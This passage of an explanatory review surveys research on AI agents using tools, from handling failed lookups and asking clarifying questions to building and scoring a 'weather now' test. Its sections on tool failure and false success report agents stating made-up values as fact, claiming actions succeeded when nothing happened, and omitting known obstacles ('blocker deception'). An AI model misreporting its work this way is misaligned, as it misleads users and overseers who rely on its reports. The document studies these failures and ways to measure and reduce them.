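| A result without the needed field, marked as a success | 14.0 |
| No data, marked as a success | 8.1 |
| A result cut off before the value, marked as a success | 3.5 |
| A server error, marked as an error | 0.0 |
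| A timeout, marked as an error | 0.0 |

The 45.3% includes replies that passed on the redaction marker as if it were the answer, so it isn't a rate of made-up numbers. Still, the contrast with the last two rows is clear. The model reported failures when the tool's output made them explicit, but often didn't when it had to infer that the call had failed. Only one of 5,111 replies gave a doubtful value with a warning.

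When Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, dishonest replies fell to 0.87%. Replacing the original instruction with one to verify the result lowered the rate only to 4.5%. The researchers concluded that the model needed an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts they examined includes instructions for when a tool fails. Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show whether the status line would also make a model reject good results.

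*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar pattern in longer tasks with real files and databases. In 2,100 runs with planted faults, four agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6 to 26%. The rate of wrong answers stated as fact reached 38% when a tool returned partial data, but when a tool refused a request outright, the agent usually admitted failure. An agent may therefore be more likely to state a wrong answer as fact when a forecast loads without the current reading than when the weather service is down.

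It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning, confident wrong answers rose by 8.3 percentage points. But in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, reasoning versions of models detected fewer faults than the ordinary versions and recovered no more often. The first result comes from switching reasoning off, while the second comes from comparing separately trained models, which may differ in other ways.

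### False success and unreported obstacles

An agent asked to perform an action can also report success when nothing happened, as Gemini did with smartwatch owners whose lights stayed off. The tool may be at fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined 34 tools that are supposed to change data in four benchmarks. In a clinical benchmark, the tool for writing to patient records reports success but by design never changes them. The benchmark's scoring program accepts the tool's message as proof. If an agent then tells the user that the record is updated, it is repeating the tool's message accurately, but the statement is false.

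In other cases, the agent has evidence of a problem but leaves it out of its answer. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that would normally need a web search while the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the limitation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, including false claims of completed actions, Sol made them four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour.

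The next release was worse in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the term "blocker deception". The company's summary, which Mowshowitz relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes these as "known obstacles", so the models had encountered the problem but left it out of their reports.

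Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Developers who use the same models in other products may need to add similar instructions. For "weather now", these could require the agent to say that the live service was down and that its figure came from a web page published that morning.

### Accurate replies that don't help the user

An agent can copy a result exactly and still give the wrong answer. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to check a claim about the operating temperature of the Si115x, an electronic component. Claude copied a table row word for word, but the row described a motor driver. A check that compared the answer only with the source text would have found no error.

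The answer "It's 9 degrees and raining in Leeds" has the same fault if it matches what the tool returned but the user is in Lisbon. Soni's benchmark can't measure how often this happens, because each task that needs a tool names a specific company, drug or other subject. An answer that includes too much, such as six accurate paragraphs about Lisbon's weather, would also count as faithful under the benchmark's labels if every detail came from the tool. The finance prompt asks for one to three sentences of context, and its sample answer adds the share price when the user wanted a company's price-to-earnings ratio.

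To detect a misreported temperature, a tester needs to compare the reply with the tool's result. If the agent looked up the wrong city, the call, the result and the reply may all name Leeds, so the tester needs separate evidence of where the user is.

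## Experiments that change training, prompts or tools

The strongest evidence about why an agent fails comes from changing one thing and running the same tasks again. If an error becomes rarer, the change either removed a contributing cause or compensated for one. Researchers have tested changes to the rewards used to train models, the instructions models receive, and the software around their tools.

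### Why training can favour a guess

Companies train chat models partly on raters' preferences. A rater sees a conversation and two possible replies and picks the better one, and training makes replies like it more likely. Suppose the conversation is just "weather now", and the replies are "12 degrees and cloudy in New York" and "Which town are you in?" Only the first looks like a complete answer. If raters give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, and the question scores 0. The question can score higher only if raters also see how the conversation continues after it.

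Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested this explanation and tested a remedy. Small models wrote several clarifying questions about each factual query. Simulated users with different intentions replied, and the models then gave their final answers. The researchers ranked highest the question that got the most users the answer they wanted. For comparison, they also ranked the same questions with a model trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies.

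On 1,960 test queries, Llama 3 had an F1 score, which both wrong and missing answers lower, of 24.8 out of 100 when it answered directly. Its score was 30.9 after training on the single-reply rankings and 36.5 after training on the outcome rankings. Across three models, ranking by outcome scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ranking by single replies. The gain must come from the ranking, since nothing else differed.

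But those models always asked a clarifying question, so the result concerns which question to ask, not when to ask one. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask posed clarifying questions about 56% of queries and scored 24.3, barely above the 23.4 it would have scored by asking equally often at random. No people rated the conversations.

Later work rewards the timing of clarifying questions separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training favours those that score best. One reward measured how much the user's reply raised a fixed model's probability of the right answer. The other added 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query and subtracted 0.3 for not asking when the query was ambiguous or asking when it was clear. Answering a clear query directly did not change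 the score.

On 1,952 financial questions, the trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. Without the timing reward, it asked about far fewer of the ambiguous questions. Prompting worked much worse than training. An untrained model that could choose whether to ask did so on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, and a prompt that made it ask every time lowered its answer score from 0.31 to 0.18. Roughly three in five of the trained model's clarifying questions were still unnecessary, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous.

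In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked clarifying questions about at most 11% of the vague versions. The researchers then trained one of the seven, Qwen3.5-27B, on a map of possible conversations. At each point, a stronger model proposed several questions and a simulated user answered them. Each question was scored on the facts it immediately drew out and the quality of the final answers it tended to lead to, with a penalty for each turn. Training favoured questions that scored higher than the alternatives at the same point.

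| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked about the vaguest requests (%) | Asked about complete requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| With a planning method that estimates uncertainty | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 85.6 | 6.4 |
| Trained by comparing questions | 91.2 | 5.2 |

Before training, the model could ask for missing details when prompted to, but it asked almost as often when nothing was missing. After training, it could tell the two cases apart, at least for requests like those in its training data. On ambiguous factual questions from another dataset, the trained model asked only 16% of the time, up from 1%.

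These experiments show that a different reward changes how agents behave, but not how much of the reluctance in commercial models comes from preference ratings. Measuring that would require retraining those models without the ratings. An agent can also ask a question at the right time and still fail after the user replies. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering correctly after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck. For example, an agent could ask "Which town?", receive "Lisbon" and still report the weather in Leeds.

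### What users think of being asked

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users looking for a product answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66 to 84% found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Someone who wants to know the temperature would presumably give up much sooner. Between 12 and 17% of users' answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, an error that cooperative simulated users don't make.

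*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific clarifying questions work better than generic ones, and that short, ambiguous queries benefit most from clarification. "Weather now" is short, so it may be one of them. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), all but one of the people who had spoken little in a meeting preferred an AI co-host that asked them questions to one that stepped in unprompted. That study recommends yes-or-no questions because they take less effort, so "Do you mean Lisbon?" may be better than "Where are you?"

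Users may also overlook an assistant's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of health chats, six participants preferred an assistant that asked for context, and three preferred the ordinary one. But only one of ten directly answered the context-seeking assistant's questions, which sometimes appeared in the middle of long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. In an earlier round with shorter replies, nearly everyone answered.

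Asking people about their preferences can make them check recommendations less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones.

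Users were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants a professional to install the lock, then recommend one who can't come within the required week. The recommendations also reflected the users' answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal reply. Either way, a user who has just answered "Lisbon" when asked for a city may not notice that the temperature is from yesterday.

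### Calculating whether a question is worth asking

An agent can also estimate the value of a question before it asks. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, do this with the tool schema:

1. A language model proposes tool calls and marks every argument it can't fill as unknown.
2. The program gives each known argument a probability of 1. An unknown argument with a fixed list of *n* allowed values gets 1/*n*, and one that accepts any text gets a number close to zero. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole call.
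3. The model proposes questions, each aimed at particular arguments. The program calculates how much the answer should raise the probability of the best call.
4. It subtracts a cost of 0.5 for each time the agent has already asked about the same argument.
5. If the best question's score is at least a tenth of the best call's current probability, the agent asks it. The reply narrows the allowed values, and the process repeats. Otherwise, the agent makes the call.

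In symbols:

score = (expected best probability after the answer − best probability now) − 0.5 × earlier questions about that argument

Suppose a weather tool accepts only the user's three saved places. Each has a probability of 1/3, and an answer would raise the highest probability to 1. The first question scores 0.67, above the threshold of 0.03, so the agent asks it. If the reply doesn't identify the place, a second question scores 0.17 and the agent asks again. A third question would score −0.33, so the agent picks a place.

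The example also shows a weakness, because the method treats the three places as equally likely even if the user is at home 85% of the time. Using that figure, a question would still score 0.15, above the threshold of 0.085. The method doesn't penalize the first question about any argument and, unlike the expected-cost rule, it counts a wrong forecast the same as a wrong payment. If the model leaves the optional unit unknown, the agent could even ask "Celsius or Fahrenheit?"

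Suri and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, now an old model, on tasks such as editing documents and booking travel. On ambiguous requests, an agent using the method got 59.7% of the tool calls fully right and asked 1.39 questions per task. An ordinary agent that could ask questions got 42.9% right with 2.68 questions, and one that also had the schema in its prompt got 55.7% right with 2.56. The method's penalty for repeated questions cut them by 18 to 27% with little effect on accuracy. But the agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request was complete. It also used about 22,000 input tokens (pieces of words) per task, compared with 14,000 to 18,000 for the simpler agents.

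Training can use the same probabilities to give more reward to confident tool calls and to questions asked under uncertainty. On When2Call, which tests whether a model chooses the right kind of response, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%, while an ordinary reward raised it to 55.0%. These figures come from the best of three training runs.

### Learning which questions are informative

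Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model, a clarifier, to watch an agent at work. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the result and either puts a question to the user or stays silent. During training, the researchers know what the user wants, so they can measure how much each exchange reveals:

reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)] ÷ *L*

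*P* is the probability that the model assigns to the text of the user's goal, and *L* is the length of that text in tokens. If "Which town?" and the reply "Lisbon" raise the probability of a one-token goal from 0.1 to 0.9, the reward is log 9, or about 2.2. The reward is about 0 for a question that reveals nothing, the same as for not asking, and it can be negative for a question that distracts the model. The simulated user gives details only in response to a specific question. If it volunteered them, it would reveal the goal whatever the clarifier asked, and vague questions would be rewarded too.

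The researchers trained the clarifier on shop tasks from tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, and tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agents, it raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions and adding 0.3 steps per task. Most of this gain came from the airline tasks, where each task changes the success rate by two percentage points. A larger, untrained clarifier asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success to 23.0%.

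Two comparisons with a single agent, Qwen3-8B, help explain the result. The agent completed 15.4% of tasks with no questions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 13.2% with a clarifier trained to score well with a model judge. A question can therefore look good without being useful. Even when the agent had the user's full goal from the start, it completed only 18.0% of tasks, so missing information caused few of its failures. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a middling limit and then levelled off or fell.

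The structured method calculates probabilities from the schema without extra training, but they are crude. The clarifier learns from past tasks with known goals and can respond to free text and tool errors. It acts only after a tool call, which is soon enough for a weather lookup that returns two Portlands but too late for an irreversible payment. Its reward has no penalty for interrupting the user, so a question that reveals very little can still score as worth asking.

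### Checking where each part of an action came from

She and her colleagues, who sorted errors into tool, parameter and interpretation errors, also built ProvenanceGuard, a program that looks for all three before a tool runs. It first checks that the tool's documented purpose fits the agent's current step. It then looks for a source for each argument in the request or in earlier results. The value need not appear word for word. For example, $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Text the agent is meant to write, such as the body of an email, is exempt. Finally, a model that isn't shown the agent's proposed action looks for other actions that the context supports equally well. If any check fails, the program blocks the call, and the agent can ask the user.

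She and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models on recorded runs. Of 148 runs with an unjustified action, mostly because the request was underspecified, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. A model judge with a single prompt missed 44.3%, and one whose prompt explained the provenance checks missed 14.7%. Both the criteria and the separate steps therefore helped. On a second benchmark with a wider mix of errors, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% and the simple judge missed 32.4%. However, ProvenanceGuard did slightly worse than the simple judge when the model was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

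It stopped 14.5% of the justified runs in the first benchmark, compared with 10.9% for the simple judge, but 34 such runs are too few to establish a difference. It intervened in 13.0% of the 326 successful runs from the second benchmark, compared with 31.2% for the simple judge. Each case cost about 1.1 cents instead of 0.3, and took 2.9 seconds with one fast model. Because the runs were recordings, the experiment doesn't show whether agents would have finished more tasks after an intervention.

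ProvenanceGuard skips tools that only read information, so it would let an agent look up the weather in New York for a user in Mombasa. An operator could extend the check to weather calls. It should then reject New York because nothing in the context supports it, but it would accept an outdated address in Leeds because that address has a valid source. If the operator forgot to count saved addresses as evidence, the check would block correct calls and cause needless questions.

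### Adding helpers for observed failures

Agents fail for different reasons, so one fixed set of helpers may not suit every agent. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) first runs an agent without helpers. Four model-based checkers then examine each failed task for broken rules, misread tool results, misunderstood context and stopping too early. One model selects the error that mattered most, and another chooses helpers to address it. The helpers include one that picks out the relevant rules, one that rewrites confusing tool results and a memory module that keeps track of what the user said. The agent then runs again with only the chosen helpers.

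On tau-bench, FAMA raised average success for four Qwen models from 26.3% to 32.6% on airline tasks and from 31.0% to 39.3% on shop tasks, compared with the same models reasoning step by step without helpers. Using every helper could lower success. For example, Qwen3-32B completed 38.0% of the shop tasks alone, 26.9% with every helper and 40.5% with the helpers FAMA selected. But on the airline tasks it did better alone (30.4%) than with FAMA (26.8%). FAMA used about 30% more tokens than the plain agent, and using every helper took 50 to 58% more.

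The researchers appear to have chosen the helpers based on failures on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gains, so the improvement on new requests may be smaller. FAMA can choose only from existing helpers. If a weather assistant's traces show unit errors, a helper that rewrites tool results might be enough. If they show that the assistant looked up the wrong places, a memory helper could fix some errors but cause others by retrieving an old address.

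### Four remedies for "weather now"

Most operators can't retrain the model, but they can change its tools and prompt. None of these studies compared the following remedies on weather requests, so the table contains predictions based on the failures they found.

| Remedy | Error it can prevent | Error that remains | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the resolved place with the forecast | The agent misses that the service substituted another town | The agent requests the wrong town | Software that expects only a temperature |
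| Add a location lookup | The agent guesses where the user is | The position is old or imprecise | Requests about a place mentioned earlier, and privacy |
| Make the tool reject an unknown place | The service silently uses the nearest town | The agent guesses New York, which the tool knows | Requests for villages or with misspelled names |
| Instruct the agent to ask | The agent guesses when it has no evidence | The agent trusts a wrong address | Requests whose place is already clear |

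The safest change is to have the weather tool return the place name with its result. This adds no questions for the user, and it lets the agent say "18 degrees in Lisbon" based on the result rather than on its own request. The user benefits only if the agent passes the name on, so the prompt should require that.

An agent that can look up the user's location needs to ask fewer questions, but it should skip the lookup when the user has already given a place. If the user has just asked about "weather in Oslo", looking up their position is pointless and may lead to a forecast for the wrong city. The tool's description could limit its use to requests where neither the message nor the earlier conversation gives a place.

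Rejecting unknown places can cause irritating over-asking, where the user names their village and the agent still asks where they are. It can also lead the agent to replace the village with a nearby city on its next try, although a developer can at least find that substitution in the trace. A better error message would list the closest matches and include an instruction to ask the user if several fit, much like the street check that protected customers with the same name.

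Instructing an agent to ask clarifying questions carries the greatest risk of needless ones. Suppose 90 of 100 weather requests come with a clear place and 10 don't. At the rates Zhang, Bao and colleagues measured for their prompt, the agent would ask for clarification on about 5 of the 10 unclear requests and about 39 of the 90 clear ones, or about eight needless questions for every useful one. Their trained model would ask on about 9 of the 10 and about 5 of the 90. The rates for weather requests could be quite different.

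A narrower instruction should do less damage. It could tell the agent to ask for the town once, and only if neither the conversation nor the location lookup supplies it. An example may also help. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) describes a prompt with a sample exchange in which a user asks where the City-County Building is, the assistant asks which city, and the user's reply settles it. The prompt also discourages repeated questions and long lists of possible meanings. For weather requests, the sample should include a second exchange in which the place is already known and the agent answers without asking.

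## How to build a test around "weather now"

An operator who adds such an instruction, or changes the weather tool, can find out whether the change helped by running the same requests before and after. For "weather now", a good test varies the tools and the information about the user's location available to the agent. Five location conditions and four sets of tools give 20 combinations, and running each combination four times gives 80 runs.

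### Setting up the 20 cells

In every run, the user types "weather now" and the system prompt gives the date and time. The conditions differ in what else the agent can learn:

- An earlier message. The user wrote "Just landed in Lisbon, do people tip here?" and the agent answered.
- A saved home. The account gives Leeds as the user's home, and nothing shows where the user is now.
- A device position that differs from home. The saved home is Leeds, but the phone was in Lisbon two minutes ago.
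- A rough internet estimate. The user's internet address suggests "Lisbon area, mobile network", which could be far from the right place.
- Nothing at all.

The agent has one of these sets of tools:

- The weather tool only, with the location as a required argument.
- The weather tool and a location lookup. The phone's position and the internet estimate are then available only through the lookup, not in the prompt. In the other three conditions, the lookup replies that location sharing is off.
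- The weather tool and a web search, which lists yesterday's page first and a current page second.
- A weather tool with a hidden default city. The location is optional, and if the agent leaves it out, the tool returns the weather for London. The tool's description doesn't mention this, but the result names the city.

The tools should return fixed readings instead of live ones, for example 7 °C for Lisbon, 14 °C for London, 21 °C for Leeds and 26 °C for Oslo. Each city has a different temperature, so the number in an answer shows which reading the agent used. Making Lisbon cold and Oslo hot also means that an agent guessing from their usual climates is unlikely to match the readings.

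### What counts as correct

A cell can have several correct responses. In this table, a town's name stands for an answer that gives the town's current reading and names the town.

| Clue to the location | Weather tool only | With location lookup | With web search | Hidden default city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier message from Lisbon | Lisbon | Lisbon, with or without a lookup | Lisbon, from the weather tool or the current page | Lisbon, at once or after the tool returns London |
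| Saved home in Leeds | Leeds, or ask | Look first, then Leeds or ask | Leeds, from the weather tool or the current page, or ask | Leeds, at once or after the tool returns London, or ask |
| Phone in Lisbon, home in Leeds | Lisbon, or both towns | Look first, then Lisbon or both towns | Lisbon or both towns, from the weather tool or current pages | Lisbon or both towns, at once or after the tool returns London |
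| Rough estimate of Lisbon | Lisbon, or ask | Look first, then Lisbon or ask | Lisbon, from the weather tool or the current page, or ask | Lisbon, at once or after the tool returns London, or ask |
| Nothing | Ask | Look first, then ask | Ask, with or without a search | Ask, before or after the tool returns London |

When the agent has the location lookup, it starts from the same text whether the user is travelling or has only a saved home. An agent that answers for Leeds without using the lookup would be right in one cell only by luck, and wrong in the other, so the answer key requires a lookup in both. The same reasoning applies to the rough-estimate and no-information conditions.

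When the agent has only a saved home address or a rough estimate of the user's location, the answer key accepts either an answer or a question, since the better choice depends on how disruptive a question would be. When the agent has no location information, "14 degrees in London" fails even though it names the city, because nothing connects the user to London.

A control request, "Weather now in Oslo", tests whether the agent reads the words it receives. The request names the city, so the agent doesn't need to ask for the location or look it up. It should run with all four tool sets, once with no other information and once with the phone in Lisbon, to check whether the agent uses the phone's location instead of Oslo. These runs add eight cells to the test.

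"Weather now in Springfield" names a town, but there are Springfields in Illinois, Missouri, Massachusetts and many other places. This prompt needs four cells, one for each tool set, and the agent gets no other information. Given only "Springfield", the weather tool should return a list of matches and no reading. The agent may ask which one the user means, give several readings labelled by state, or answer for one if it names the state and mentions that there are others. With four runs per cell, the controls add 48 runs, for a total of 128.

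### A completed score sheet

The sheet scores each step separately. In this example, the user mentioned landing in Lisbon and the weather tool had the hidden default.

| Step | What to check | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Current conditions, in the right place | The reply is about Lisbon now | Pass |
| Choosing the tool | A tool that can supply a current reading | Called `get_weather` | Pass |
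| Filling the arguments | Location is Lisbon; unit is valid or omitted | Sent no location | Fail |
| Using the result | Noticed the city, unit and time | Result said "London, 14 °C, 14:50"; no second call | Fail |
| Writing the answer | Matches the result, names the town, fits the request | "It's 14 degrees in Lisbon." | Fail |
| Asking questions | Asked only if necessary | Asked nothing; no question was necessary | Pass |

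Below the table, the scorer notes that the user did not get the right weather and that the agent first failed at the arguments step. If the agent had noticed "London" and called the tool again with "Lisbon", it would have failed only that step. A scorer who couldn't see the tool result would probably accept the answer, since 14 degrees is believable for Lisbon.

When the agent correctly asks for the town, the test needs one more exchange, because the agent may still answer incorrectly once it knows the town. The scorer marks the question first, then marks the remaining steps after the user replies "Lisbon".

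### Four ways to score a run

A program can compare each tool call with a reference call. The best-known benchmark of this kind is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, now in its fourth version. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to convert a call into a syntax tree, a structured breakdown of its parts, so that the program can check the tool's name and arguments without running the tool. For the Oslo request, the program would look for `get_weather` with Oslo as the location, and it would need a list of acceptable forms, such as "Oslo" and "Oslo, Norway".

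This method covers two rows of the score sheet, the tool and the arguments. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) points out that functions in BFCL v4 return only the arguments they receive, so the score doesn't show whether a model can use a real result. When the right response is not to call a tool, BFCL checks only that the model made no call. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that a model that doesn't respond may do well on this part. If the model has no information about the location, a blank reply to "weather now" would pass, and so would an invented temperature.

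ToolSandbox, the simulated phone with a location setting, uses milestones, which are events that must occur during a run. A tester could require a location lookup followed by a weather call for Lisbon. The agent can take extra steps between them, and the tester can list forbidden events, such as a call for a town that appears nowhere in the context. However, a sensible sequence of steps may not include the milestones the tester expected. Ross and colleagues note that when a request lacks information, ToolSandbox checks only whether the model made a call, not what it did instead.

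Tau-bench (τ-bench) mainly checks the final state. The customer database must match the one correct outcome, and the agent's replies must contain certain strings of text (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). This works well for cancelling an order, but a weather request doesn't change the database, so the database would be correct even if the agent did nothing. The score would depend entirely on the text check. If the correct temperature were 7 degrees, a search for "7" would accept "17 degrees" and reject "seven degrees".

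A model judge can accept "seven degrees" and recognise that "Whereabouts are you?" is a request for the location. It can also be wrong, and it may give the same run a different verdict next time.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and rejected 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Scoring method | Runs reviewed | Verdicts rejected (%) |
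|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final state and text checks | 112 | 9.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 13.5 |
| BFCL v4 | Call matching and simulated state | 200 | 20.0 |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 30.5 |

The table shows that exact checks can be wrong as often as judges. In one τ²-Bench task, the user cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly said $708, but the exact check failed it for not writing "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, the user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the conversation to a human without processing either return, which left the database unchanged, and the check passed it. The table doesn't rank the scoring methods, because the benchmarks have different tasks and the experts reviewed only one agent on each.

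For "weather now", a program should check the tool, the arguments, and the number and unit in the answer. A judge or a person can then decide whether a question was sensible and whether the answer was clear. Vaghasiya and colleagues use a similar order in their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, where a judge can't overrule a failed program check. Experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts, and in the other 19 cases the benchmark was too strict. The team wrote new tasks for Tool-Veritas, so the comparison with the older benchmarks isn't controlled.

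### Current versions and standings

Sierra, which makes customer service agents, released tau-bench in 2024. Victor Barres, who works on the benchmark, dates the second version to June 2025 and the third to 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the third version corrects many older tasks and adds voice calls and a banking section, in which agents must find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

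The best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks at launch. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* later ranked GPT-5.5 first with 37.4%. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) dates that ranking to May 2026, before the GPT-6 models. Leading models regularly exceed 80% on the older airline, shop and telecom tasks. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page showed GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks with 80.0%. OpenRouter runs the benchmark to compare the companies that host models, so this ranking doesn't make GPT-5.1 the best model available.

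Sierra has also published a successor, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, which evaluates agents that build other agents. The company now regards reliable customer service as a basic requirement.

CAR-bench, a benchmark for assistants in cars, is closer to the Springfield request because it scores ambiguous requests separately. In its organisers' own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80% of ordinary tasks in all three attempts, but only 46% of those that required it to resolve an ambiguity. GPT-5.2 completed 61% and 42%. Neither is a current model, but the gap is a good reason to report results for Springfield separately from those for Oslo.

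### Counting questions and pairs

Two rates describe how well an agent decides when to ask:

needed-question rate = runs with a suitable question ÷ runs where the agent must ask

needless-question rate = runs with a question ÷ runs where the location is already clear

In this test, the agent must ask in the four cells with no information. The location is clear in 16 cells: four with the earlier message, four with the phone in Lisbon, and eight with Oslo. Runs with Springfield, or with only a saved home or a rough estimate, count towards neither asking rate because asking is optional there. An agent that always asks scores 100% on both rates, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

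Paired accuracy measures both skills together by counting a pair as correct only if the agent handles both requests correctly. For example, with no other information, the agent must answer "weather now in Oslo" and ask about "weather now". Liu and colleagues point out that an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the request and acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

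The two separate scores don't determine paired accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 90 of 100 complete requests correctly and asks about 60 of the 100 incomplete versions. It has failed 10 complete requests and 40 incomplete ones. If those 10 failures belong to the same pairs as some of the 40, only 40 pairs contain a failure and paired accuracy is 60%. If they all belong to other pairs, 50 pairs contain a failure and paired accuracy is 50%. In general:

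highest paired accuracy = the lower of the two scores

lowest paired accuracy = the sum of the two scores − 100%, or zero if that is negative

If an agent scored 90% on the complete requests and 60% on the other side of the pairs, and the failures were unrelated, its paired accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. An agent with 60% on both sides could also have a paired accuracy of 54%, but it would fail 40% of the complete requests instead of 10%. A report should therefore give the score for each side as well as the paired figure.

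With four runs each of "weather now" and the Oslo request, there is no natural way to match individual runs. The simplest solution is to multiply the two success rates for each pair of requests, then average the products across pairs. An agent that answers the Oslo request in all four runs and asks a clarifying question in two of the four "weather now" runs scores 1 × 0.5, or 50%, for that pair.

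### How far chance can move the score

If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If an agent scores 50% over 80 runs, the margin of error is about 11 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%. If two agents each score near 50% over 80 runs, the margin for the difference between them is about 15 points. Narrowing the margin for one agent to 5 points would take about 385 runs.

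Rates based on only some of the cells are less certain. The needed-question rate comes from 16 runs, so a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of nearly 25 points. Running each of that rate's four cells 16 times would reduce the margin to about 12 points.

Even the 11-point margin can be too narrow. Four runs of the same cell use identical text, so they may all pass or all fail, which shows little about how the agent would handle other requests. In the worst case, the 80 runs count as only 20 independent ones, and the margin for claims about other requests is about 22 points. Adding new wordings and towns is therefore more useful than repeating the same request many times.

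Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same model and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The benchmark's judge writes new criteria on every run, which may add to the variation, but chance in the agent's own runs could produce much of it. If each task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing (the average in the experiment), the standard deviation of the scores would be 4.7 points, compared with the 5.4 observed.

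Users also care whether an agent keeps getting a request right. If an agent is right 90% of the time, someone who types "weather now" each weekday morning has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five correct answers in a week, so about two weeks in five would include a mistake.

This calculation applies to one request with a 90% chance of success each time. An agent could also average 90% by always passing 18 cells and always failing the other two. In that case, 90% of its cells would pass five times in a row, but users in the other two would never get a correct answer. GPT-5.5's banking results suggest that it is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. It passed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. If every task had a 37.4% chance of success on each attempt, it would have passed only about 2% on all four.

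Repeated runs can also change which model looks better. On CAR-bench, GPT-5.2 averaged 68% on single attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67%, but over three attempts Opus led 58% to 53%.

Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time is also consistent. On Princeton's leaderboard page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, one agent scored 0.72 out of 1 for consistent outcomes but got only 21.3% of tasks right. Another scored 0.68 and got 58.4% right.

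### When people disagree with the answer key

Mistakes in an answer key can remain for years. The Princeton page lists known problems in 24 of tau-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous descriptions. A separate page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives results for the remaining 26.

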